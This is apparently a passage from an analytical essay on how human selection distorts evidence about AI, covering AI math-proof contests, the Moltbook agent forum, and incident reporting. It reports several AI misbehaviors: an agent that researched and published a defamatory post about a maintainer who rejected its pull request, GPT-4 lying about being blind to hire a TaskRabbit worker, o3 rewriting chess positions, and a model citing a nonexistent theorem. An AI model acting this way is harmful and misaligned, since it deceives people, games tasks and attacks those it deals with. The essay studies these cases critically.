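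Version A's error on problem 7 was especially hard to see. The proof relied on a property of the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, but the property holds only under finiteness assumptions that the proof did not justify. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which presents an AI proof checker, calls this error highly concealed. Before testing the checker on the proof, the researchers had to narrow the search by cutting the proof down to the relevant half and adding an assumption whose absence would otherwise have diverted the checker from the error.

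Feng and colleagues also report a case in which human selection replaced computation. Two people sampled the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model on problem 10 and combined its best outputs. The resulting method was as efficient as the one version A had found on its own, and the model needed much less computation to produce it.

The similar totals, six for Aletheia and five for OpenAI, do not show that human help made no difference, because the two companies used different models and only problems 5, 9 and 10 appear on both lists. OpenAI also published an attempt at every problem, including those it did not believe were correct, while Aletheia withheld its answer when it could not find a convincing proof. Withholding those answers was a useful kind of selection performed by the AI component.

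Other participants disclosed less. Several submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations between mathematicians and models. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that human involvement raises the question "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The organizers decided to run the next batch themselves.

### From 700 problems to five new results

Everyone knew how many problems First Proof contained. Reports of AI solving open problems often omit this number, and an earlier study of Aletheia shows how much difference it can make. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia all 700 problems then marked open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

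| Stage | Number left | What removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | |
| Candidate answers | 212 | Aletheia's own checking |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | Ambiguity, for example in open-ended questions |
| Technically correct | 63 | Fundamental flaws |
| Correct as Erdős meant the question | 13 | Misread or faulty problem statements |
| Apparently new | 5 | Solutions that already existed |

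Aletheia's own filter kept 30% of the problems, which is 1.7 bits of selection. People then reduced 212 candidates to five new results, which is another 5.4 bits, so most of the filtering was human. This human filtering was slow. Mathematicians, mostly non-specialists in the relevant areas, first cut the pool to 27 promising candidates, and specialists then examined these in detail.

Choosing which of 700 problems to report can't make the agent more likely to solve any given one, as retrying can, but it can greatly change how capable the agent looks. Someone who saw only the 13 good answers would think Aletheia could be trusted on research questions, even though those were only 6.5% of its gradable answers.

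The agent was only partly responsible for the 50 technically correct but useless answers. Nobody had given Aletheia the database's definitions, so it often chose a different but legitimate meaning for a technical term. Some problem statements were also wrong. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a nontrivial question that matched Erdős's own paper, and outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated it. Computer-checked proofs do not prevent this, because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one Erdős intended.

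The slowest step was finding out whether a solution already existed. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and asked more experts. Of the other eight good answers, five identified published solutions and three were apparently independent rediscoveries. One rediscovery solved a problem very close to one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Three of the five new results solved only part of a problem, and the experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

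Feng and colleagues emphasized these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They observe that people who argue that AI speeds up science tend to present the successes and leave out the time others spent checking wrong answers. For their own write-up, they also rewrote the agent's solutions and fixed minor inaccuracies, but left the core arguments unchanged.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, so no one chose the problems. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave those it didn't solve to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro along with the failed attempt, and gave those still unsolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. No one offered guidance on particular problems, so the retries count as part of the AI component.

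The first pass proposed answers to 82 of the 200 conjectures, the second to 26 of the remaining 118, and the third to 17 of the remaining 92. The yield fell from 41% to 22% and then to 18%, although each later pass used a stronger model and could build on earlier work. A decline would be expected if the easier conjectures were answered first. A separate model review upheld 84% of the 125 answers, which cover a little over half of the 200 conjectures.

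The model still misread some questions. It refuted some conjectures with examples that the mathematicians who posed them had surely meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point, which the model itself labeled a "literal counterexample". People checked for such misreadings in the Erdős study, but no one did here, so the true share of useful answers is probably lower than half. That share is still far above the 13 in 700 of the earlier study, although fresh conjectures may be easier than problems that have stayed open for decades.

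OpenAI released a much larger set of results on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the set covers 372 of about 4,000 major open problems that OpenAI gave to a model, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% come with a complete computer-checked proof. Readers can calculate the success rate because the total is known, but OpenAI disclosed the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether a person steered the model toward the other answers. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that any assessment of AI mathematics should consider human interventions and the history of review, which can't be judged from the final proof alone.

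### The second batch

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) removed every opportunity for human selection during a run. They accepted only public models and scaffolds that call public models. They started each system on a fresh cloud machine under their control and gave it a file with ten new problems. The system then had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. The organizers also published the code, logs and costs.

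Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three read each solution, and the editors combined their reports into a verdict of essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two verdicts counted as a pass. The referees have as much expertise as the people who chose among Aletheia's solutions, but they do not improve a system's score, because each system gets only one submission per problem.

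| System | Base model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing proof, but no single system passed more than six. To get all seven, a mathematician would have had to run all four systems and recognize the right proofs among the wrong ones.

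Technical failures complicate the comparison. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated server errors at OpenAI. Abouzaid and colleagues think the system could plausibly have produced a flawless solution otherwise. This is probably why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as six or seven. ChatGPT's flawless solution to the same problem came from a separate retry, without which it would have passed four problems instead of five. With only ten problems, a rerun after a technical fault can change a score noticeably, even though it doesn't pick the better of two proofs.

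Some of the unaided work was very good. Problem 5 asked whether a certain randomly evolving system can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil found a different proof with a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. But on problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and that paper contains no such theorem.

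The referees' reports also suggest what human correction could have added. The best solutions to problems 8 and 10 needed major revisions, meaning that the approach might work but an expert would have to repair it. One referee estimated that an expert would need from two days to perhaps a week to fix ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10. Such repairs might have raised the total from seven to nine, but the experts would have been contributing to the mathematics itself, which is much more than choosing between finished attempts.

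Checking the answers was a large task. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that some correct solutions were so strangely written that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The referees found that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hard ones. A user who chooses between such proofs on a quick impression could easily pick a bad one.

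### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) again specifies one attempt per problem, no further interaction and anonymous refereeing. The problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages. The organizers ran five systems between October 2 and 5, each for up to 24 hours. They introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so a system scores better by withholding a proof it can't complete than by submitting a wrong one.

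First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one query per problem. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. These counts cover only correctness, and the writing and citations were often worse. According to the announcement, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, which seems to credit ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors.

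*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the referees' scores for each problem. The scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. ProofCouncil reached this threshold on three problems where GPT-6 Astra did not. But GPT-6 Astra, which is one of the models ProofCouncil uses, scored 0.67 on the one problem that ProofCouncil missed. More checking and retrying did not help on every problem.

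ProofCouncil solved two more of the ten problems than GPT-6 Astra, but it cost $1,888 compared with $36, about 52 times as much. ProofCouncil calls its models many times and checks their output, so the scaffold now does part of what people did by hand in February.

But a scaffold does not always improve on its model. MerLean, which also uses GPT-6 Astra, passed only four problems. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed three and left some unanswered. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none.

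Such differences may be partly due to the quality of the checking. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Ansatz, their scaffold for mathematical research. When its agents reviewed their own work on the second batch, they rejected only three of 831 submissions, which is 0.005 bits of selection per submission. A fresh reviewer then rejected 20 of 206 results that the agents had accepted. The 206 were not a random sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that self-review filtered out very little.

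Several reviews can also miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but another AI checker, OSVerify, found an error that broke the proof.

### What the totals can and can't tell us

The results from June and October show that AI systems can do research mathematics without people retrying, steering or choosing for them. The best system passed six problems in June and nine in October, with nobody intervening or picking the better attempt. The June problems had taken professional mathematicians anywhere from a few hours to several months, so they were not contest exercises.

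The figures below show why subtracting one batch from another doesn't measure how much the people contributed in February.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Human help during runs | Varied | None | None |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Solved by OpenAI's model | At least 5, with help | 5 | 7 |
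| Solved by at least one system | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The eight for February combines OpenAI's list with Aletheia's. Moskowitz gives a more cautious figure of at least six.

OpenAI's model solved five problems with help in February and five without help in June. The equal totals do not show that help made no difference, because the June model was newer and the June problems allowed for longer proofs. For example, the totals would also be equal if help had added two solutions in February, and by June the better model had added three while the harder questions had reduced the total by one.

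The organizers also chose problems partly by testing them on AI systems. Before the second batch, they gave the candidate problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and the models solved none of the final ten. This is also human selection, but it works against the AI. If each batch starts just beyond what current models can solve quickly, the totals will only partly reflect improvements in ability. Ten problems is also a very small sample, and the grading rules changed each time.

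Aletheia's results are the cleanest measurement, because both versions faced the same problems and humans only chose between them. That choice raised the result from an average of 4.5 to 6. This gain was measured with two attempts, expert judges and a single batch, so it is weak evidence about someone who makes fifty attempts or can't tell a good proof from a bad one. Measuring the effect of OpenAI's kind of help would require testing the same model with and without that help, after its training had stopped, which is also the comparison that coding agents need.

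Even in the strict batches, people found the questions and stated them precisely before the runs, then judged the answers afterward, much as Knuth did with his cycles. Abouzaid and colleagues say that First Proof tests only the last stage of research, after someone has worked out what to ask. Nikhil Srivastava, another of the organizers, told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, and that it took a mathematician to recognize the one really good question among them.

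## Which agent behavior the public gets to see

First Proof reported failures along with successes, but most people learn about agents from screenshots, viral posts and news stories, where nobody counts the unremarkable runs. An operator (the person who sets up and runs an agent) may prompt it to do something striking. Users post the runs that surprise them, and audiences share the most surprising posts.

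### How a rare behavior comes to look common

Suppose an agent threatens its user in 0.1% of runs, and users post half of those runs but only 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million runs, 1,000 contain a threat. Users post 500 of these and 999 of the other 999,000. About a third of the posted runs therefore contain a threat, more than 300 times the true rate.

Posting multiplies the odds of seeing the behavior by the ratio of the two posting rates, here 500. If audiences then share posts about threats 20 times as often as other posts, the odds rise by another factor of 20, and 91% of shared posts will show a threat.

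Users in this example post about one run in 667, which is 9.4 bits of selection. The distribution shifts by only 2.4 bits, but that is enough to make a very rare behavior look routine.

Estimating the agent's propensity from the posts requires knowing how often users post each kind of run. If the agent made threats in only 0.01% of runs, and users posted half of those runs but only 0.01% of ordinary ones, a third of the posts would still show a threat. Selection can also hide behavior, since users discard many bad runs before anyone else sees them.

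### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, modeled on Reddit. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model tools, memory files and a "heartbeat" timer that runs it at intervals. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

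The most alarming posts were a small part of Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used a keyword search and found anti-human content in 0.43% of early posts and Crustafarianism in 0.51%. The anti-human keywords included the phrase "humans are", so the 0.43% figure is probably too high. Talk of consciousness was much more common, at about 10%.

People were also involved in ways that visitors couldn't see. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million claimed agents, and journalists found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

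Li tried to identify which accounts people were steering. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores above 1.

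Over fourteen days, Li collected 226,938 posts and found 55,932 accounts. Of these, 9,838 had the five posts that the method requires. Li labeled 15.3% of this group autonomous because they scored below 0.5. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and 29.9% fell in between. The method could not classify the 82% of accounts with fewer posts, so only 2.7% of all accounts were labeled autonomous and 9.6% human-influenced.

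Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. The last column of the table shows how far each theme's share of content fell after a site shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
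| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

Li attributes the first four themes to people, traces "my human" to the site's instructions to agents, and leaves the origin of secret languages undecided. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six first accounts. If four classifiable accounts were picked at random, there would be a 51% chance that none was autonomous. In the days before the shutdown, when only 9.2% of active accounts looked autonomous, the chance would have been 68%. Also, the first account to use a keyword may not be the one that made the theme popular.

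A large fall in the last column also doesn't show that people had been sustaining a theme. "My human" fell further than consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, although Li thinks the phrase came from the site's instructions.

### The shutdown as a check

Li used the shutdown to test the labels. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts and ready to step in.

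But every agent needed a person to reconnect it, even if it ran entirely on a timer, so the agents that returned early were those whose owners were paying attention. Attentive owners may be more likely to dictate posts, but they may also just enjoy watching what their agents do.

The details of the shutdown are also inconsistent. The start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart, but the introduction gives the start date as February 1 instead of January 31, which would make the gap 44 hours. Li may therefore have ended the "before" period a day too early. Even with the later start, Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline, and *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a post from that day.

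Li also writes in one place that human-run agents came back first after the restart, and in another that agents on timers did. Li uses the second account to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the three days after the restart. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### What irregular timing can mean

An agent can post irregularly without anyone steering it. Suppose one wakes every 30 minutes and always posts, but runs on a laptop that its owner keeps open for eight hours a day. It makes 16 posts a day, with 15 gaps of 30 minutes and one of 16.5 hours. The coefficient of variation of these gaps is about 2.6, so Li's method would put the agent in the most irregular group.

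Even an agent on a server that never shuts down will post at uneven intervals if it decides at each wake-up whether to post. If it posts with probability q each time, independently of its earlier choices, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q). It would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

Lewis makes the same objection without the arithmetic. Regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation, but an automated agent can also post irregularly, for example because another agent mentioned it or its owner ran out of credit. One of Lewis's examples, an agent called Dominus, once posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Dominus also wrote an early post about error correction, which seems to be the post Li identifies as the start of the consciousness theme. If so, the account that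 Li labeled human-influenced was at least partly automated.

A larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end, and classified 99 of them as irregular. Many of these accounts acted more than once a minute, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. This shows that irregular accounts can be fully automated, though the study doesn't replicate Li's test, because it includes comments, which Li left out, and uses a lower threshold.

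Fast posting doesn't rule out human direction, though. Li found that four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the first ten days, and posted nearly all of theirs on a single day. Software clearly posted these comments, but presumably because someone had set up a campaign.

Li also checked whether irregular accounts wrote differently. Promotional language, signs of completing an assigned task and exaggerated talk about being an AI had no significant association with timing, and neither did the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li concludes that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. This may be right, but the same result would appear if timing were a poor measure of human influence. Li didn't know the true degree of human involvement in any of the accounts, so the study can't show which explanation is correct.

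The label "autonomous" can also mislead, because a timer determines when an agent posts but not what it posts about. OpenClaw agents read their personality from a file called SOUL.md, which the owner can write. An owner could use it to tell an agent to be a prophet of machine consciousness and then never touch the agent again. The agent would post at regular intervals, but on a theme its owner chose.

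How closely agents follow such personas is unclear. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts with the personas they declared and found a clear match for only 5.8% of posts, barely above the 5% expected if posts and personas were paired at random. But a short public description can leave out most of an owner's instructions, and more than half of the posts in the full dataset were coded commands for trading a token, which would match few personas.

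Moltbook's staff also influenced what agents did. The site told agents to download a checklist from its server at regular intervals and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of these instructions and found that agents largely ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. Neither of Li's labels captures this influence, which reached both regular and irregular accounts.

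The exposed database and the fake screenshots are therefore better reasons than the timing data to distrust Moltbook's most famous posts. They show that people could easily have produced such posts, but not that people did so in each case. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on Moltbook, rightly limits its findings to the text because it did not check that every account was non-human.

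### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A single agent's behavior should be easier to trace than a whole website's. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project wanted such contributions to come from people. Willison (2026) wrote at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice".

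The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping, suggested that he felt threatened by AI, and used personal information the agent had found online. Shambaugh published his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the story spread widely. It looked as though an agent had attacked someone for blocking its goal.

About a week later the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, lets readers separate some of the human contribution from the agent's, though much of it rests on the operator's word.

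The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog often about its work. The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and to support free speech, but also not to be an asshole. Misspellings such as "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some of these lines. Others read like AI prose, and the file included an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added or changed.

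Beyond giving instructions, the operator chose to supervise the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator did not read the blog post before the agent published it. This is equivalent to accepting 100% of approval prompts, with no selection by the operator. After the agent reported angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

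By the operator's account, the agent decided on its own to research Shambaugh, then write and publish the post attacking him. It later wrote an apology. The operator's statement includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

Shambaugh looked for independent evidence in the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, in a style very different from the operator's. This is good evidence that software wrote the post, but much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those eight hours.

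Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. To support the last possibility, he cites Li's study as showing that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li found irregular timing in 54.8% of the accounts that could be classified, which is a much weaker claim. The other two estimates seem reasonable, although the operator is anonymous and had an obvious motive to play down their own part.

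If the operator's account is true, the agent's persistence is not very surprising, because it was instructed not to back down. Its choice of a harmful method is more informative, because the instructions the operator disclosed were belligerent but otherwise fairly ordinary. Nothing in them suggested investigating a maintainer and attacking him by name, and Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

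The case doesn't show how often such attacks happen. Ehsani and colleagues' collection alone includes nearly 10,000 agent pull requests that maintainers left unmerged, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one. That suggests they were rare, but most of those agents probably had no blog and no instruction to stand their ground. The relevant rate is the one among agents set up like MJ Rathbun, and nobody knows how many of those there were or how many quietly accepted a refusal.

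### Counting reports of misbehavior

Several projects collect reports of AI systems behaving badly, often from users' own posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, which covers the matplotlib case, shows how thin the evidence behind an entry can be. It lists six reports, but Shambaugh wrote four of them. A fifth is an Ars Technica article that the outlet retracted because it contained quotes fabricated by AI (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). The entry still lists the operator as unknown.

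A collection like this can establish that a behavior occurs, since one genuine case with a complete log is enough to show it. Developers can also use a detailed case to decide what to test for. A screenshot alone is weaker evidence because it may leave out the prompt that produced the behavior.

Collections of reports can't establish how often a behavior occurs. The expected number of reports is the number of runs, times the share of runs in which the behavior occurs, times the chance that someone reports it. Suppose that reports of agents deleting files rise from 100 a month to 500. If people now run agents three times as often and publicity has made them two-thirds more likely to report a deletion, the share of runs in which agents delete files hasn't changed.

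The number of incidents in a database also depends on how its editors count. The AI Incident Database groups later cases with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" of the first one. This keeps the collection readable, but a hundred similar failures may appear as a single incident.

If the total number of runs is known, reports give a minimum rate. For example, 200 genuine reports from 100 million runs mean the behavior occurs at least twice per million runs. The true rate could be a thousand times higher if most users who see the behavior don't report it.

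Comparing how often two kinds of misbehavior appear within a collection is risky too, because people report dramatic failures more readily than dull ones. The developers in Tang and colleagues' study mostly objected to misunderstandings and ignored instructions, and hardly ever to hard-to-reverse damage. Someone who knew coding agents only from viral posts about deleted databases would probably expect the opposite. The developers in the study had also chosen to share their logs, but they didn't share only their strangest sessions.

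### Lessons from ape language research

Striking examples can mislead researchers too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They argue that much of the evidence for it is too weak to settle the matter, though they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

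In the best-known anecdote from the ape research, Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers noted such feats without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. The apes' apparent skill therefore came partly from which signs people remembered and partly from the trainers' cues.

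Summerfield and colleagues find a similar problem in a famous story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for small jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

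They also criticize some experiments for lacking a control condition, without which the experiments can't separate scheming from following instructions or making mistakes. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as hacking, though these might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the result for OpenAI's o3, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. They recommend that researchers publish such rates alongside their examples, with a clear description of the circumstances.

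They also respond to objections they expect from other researchers, one of which is that anecdotes are good enough when the concern is the worst case. They answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. A single bad call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so an observer has to see whether it happens again. This is a good reply to claims about an agent's tendencies, but a single case can still matter when the harm is severe. A behavior that occurs once in a million runs will occur about 100 times a day if people start 100 million runs a day.

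Another objection is that the capability to scheme is dangerous regardless of how inclined a model is to use it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the capability creates a risk, but consider the risk a lesser one because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is only reassuring if people give sensible instructions, and MJ Rathbun's operator mostly told the agent to decide for itself.

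They concede that ape research is an imperfect comparison because AI improves so quickly. Adding every possible control condition could delay a study until it has lost much of its value. They still think the field has favored speed too much.

Complete records allowed Terrace to detect the trainers' influence. In the matplotlib case, the operator published the agent's personality file and quoted a few messages, but did not release the full log. Without it, nobody else can check whether the operator asked for the attack.

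## Dividing credit and blame between the AI and the person

Even a full log of the matplotlib case wouldn't settle how much blame the operator deserves. That depends on who caused the attack, whose goal it served and who is responsible for it. People often treat these three questions as one, but the answers can differ.

An AI, Aletheia, did most of the causal work on a paper about eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, but people set the goal and took responsibility for the result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians supplied the question, which they had left open in earlier work, and that Aletheia produced all the mathematics without their help. People then wrote the final version and did not list Aletheia as an author, reasoning that authors are accountable for everything in a paper and that only humans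 can bear that responsibility.

### Who caused the outcome

In the 50-step task, the agent succeeds 8% of the time alone and 59% of the time with a careful reviewer. One could credit the reviewer with the 51 percentage points she adds and the agent with the other 8. But without the agent she would have nothing to review, so one could also say that the agent adds all 59.

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide credit among AI models that work together. It explains the method as assembling the group one member at a time and measuring how much each adds on joining. Each member's credit is the average of these amounts over all possible joining orders. A person and an AI can join in only two orders. The calculation below assumes that the person alone would achieve nothing.

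| Order of joining | Points the AI adds | Points the person adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 8 | 51 |
| Person first | 59 | 0 |
| Average | 33.5 | 25.5 |

Now suppose the person could do the task alone 40% of the time. The AI adds 8 points if it joins first and 19 if it joins second, so its credit is 13.5. The person adds 40 or 51, so hers is 45.5. Changing this baseline has cut the AI's credit by more than half, although neither party has done anything differently.

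If she could succeed 70% of the time by herself, the AI's credit would be −1.5 points, because the pair would do worse than she would alone. She might still use the agent to save time, which this calculation does not include.

The AI's baseline matters just as much. Suppose an automatic checker in the scaffold raises the agent's solo success to 30%, while the pair still reaches 59% and the person alone achieves nothing. The AI's credit rises to 44.5. The person's falls to 14.5, even if she reviews as carefully as before, because the checker could now do part of her job.

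In the original example, the two parties succeed 8% and 0% of the time alone and 59% of the time together. The other 51 points exist only because the two work together, and the Shapley value gives half of them to each. *Compositional RL* lists four requirements that, together, only the Shapley value meets: the credits must sum to the total, interchangeable parties must get equal credit, a party that never changes the outcome must get none, and credits from separate games must add up when the games are combined. These are sensible requirements for a fair division, but they don't establish a natural boundary between the two contributions.

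About 86% of the successful runs would have failed without the reviewer, and all would have failed without the agent. These percentages add up to 186%, so they can't be parts of one total.

The result also depends on how many parties share the credit. Suppose the model and the scaffold count as separate parties, and they are the only pair that can achieve anything without the third. The person's credit then drops from 25.5 points to 17, and the model and scaffold get 21 each. Even three parties may be too few. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper that draws on the US law of agency, attributes an agent's behavior jointly to trainers, hosts, application developers and users.

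Assigning blame also requires a baseline. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) criticize Shapley-based methods for tending to blame whoever contributes most to a task. Their method instead measures how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference action. The reviewed agent fails 41% of the time, so the decision to use it gets no blame if the alternative was a person who fails 60% of the time. If that person would have failed only 30% of the time, the decision gets 11 percentage points of blame, which the method reduces if the agent saved money or effort.

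### Whose goal it was

If a user reruns a failed task twenty times until it works, an onlooker will probably conclude that somebody badly wanted the result, but may not be able to tell whether it was the user or the AI.

The simplest answer is to assign both credit and blame to the user. This fits the idea of "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated with Google Maps. In a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he notes that the software plans routes far better than he does but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. When a driver asks for a new route after every road closure, only the driver has the goal of reaching the destination.

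Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that an autonomous agent must generate its own goals and must be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the world. They think language models fail the first requirement and partly fail the second. This supports crediting the user with the persistence. The model does nothing between runs, and if the user loses interest after the third failure, the project ends, however determined the agent seemed during each run.

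Some evidence suggests that users also supply most of the goals. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze 638 conversations between people and chat systems. They broke each goal into checkable requirements and traced who introduced or prompted each one. People did 75–89% of the goal shaping, depending on the task type, while models did nearly all the execution. Models influenced details more than overall aims, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more new requirements than users did.

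Agents introduced a smaller share of the requirements than chat systems did (6% versus 47% in data analysis, 18% versus 38% in planning, and 5% versus 33% in writing). The agents' greater freedom to act did not give them more influence over the goal. However, these agents used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models, and the agent and chat logs came from different datasets.

Tool AI may also be less passive than the Google Maps example suggests. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on Gwern.net, points out that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. A system built only to answer questions could therefore answer them better by acting.

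Another view is that the user and the AI together are the agent. Flint makes the best argument for this in *The ground of optimization*, which is that it often makes no sense to look for the one part of a system that does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it would be absurd to ask whether the liver is pursuing money. Flint also describes a team building a house in a sealed chamber. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day, and the whole system still tends toward a finished house. Similarly, a user may restart a crashed AI, and the AI may work around a mistake in the user's instructions, so the two together are more reliable than either would be alone.

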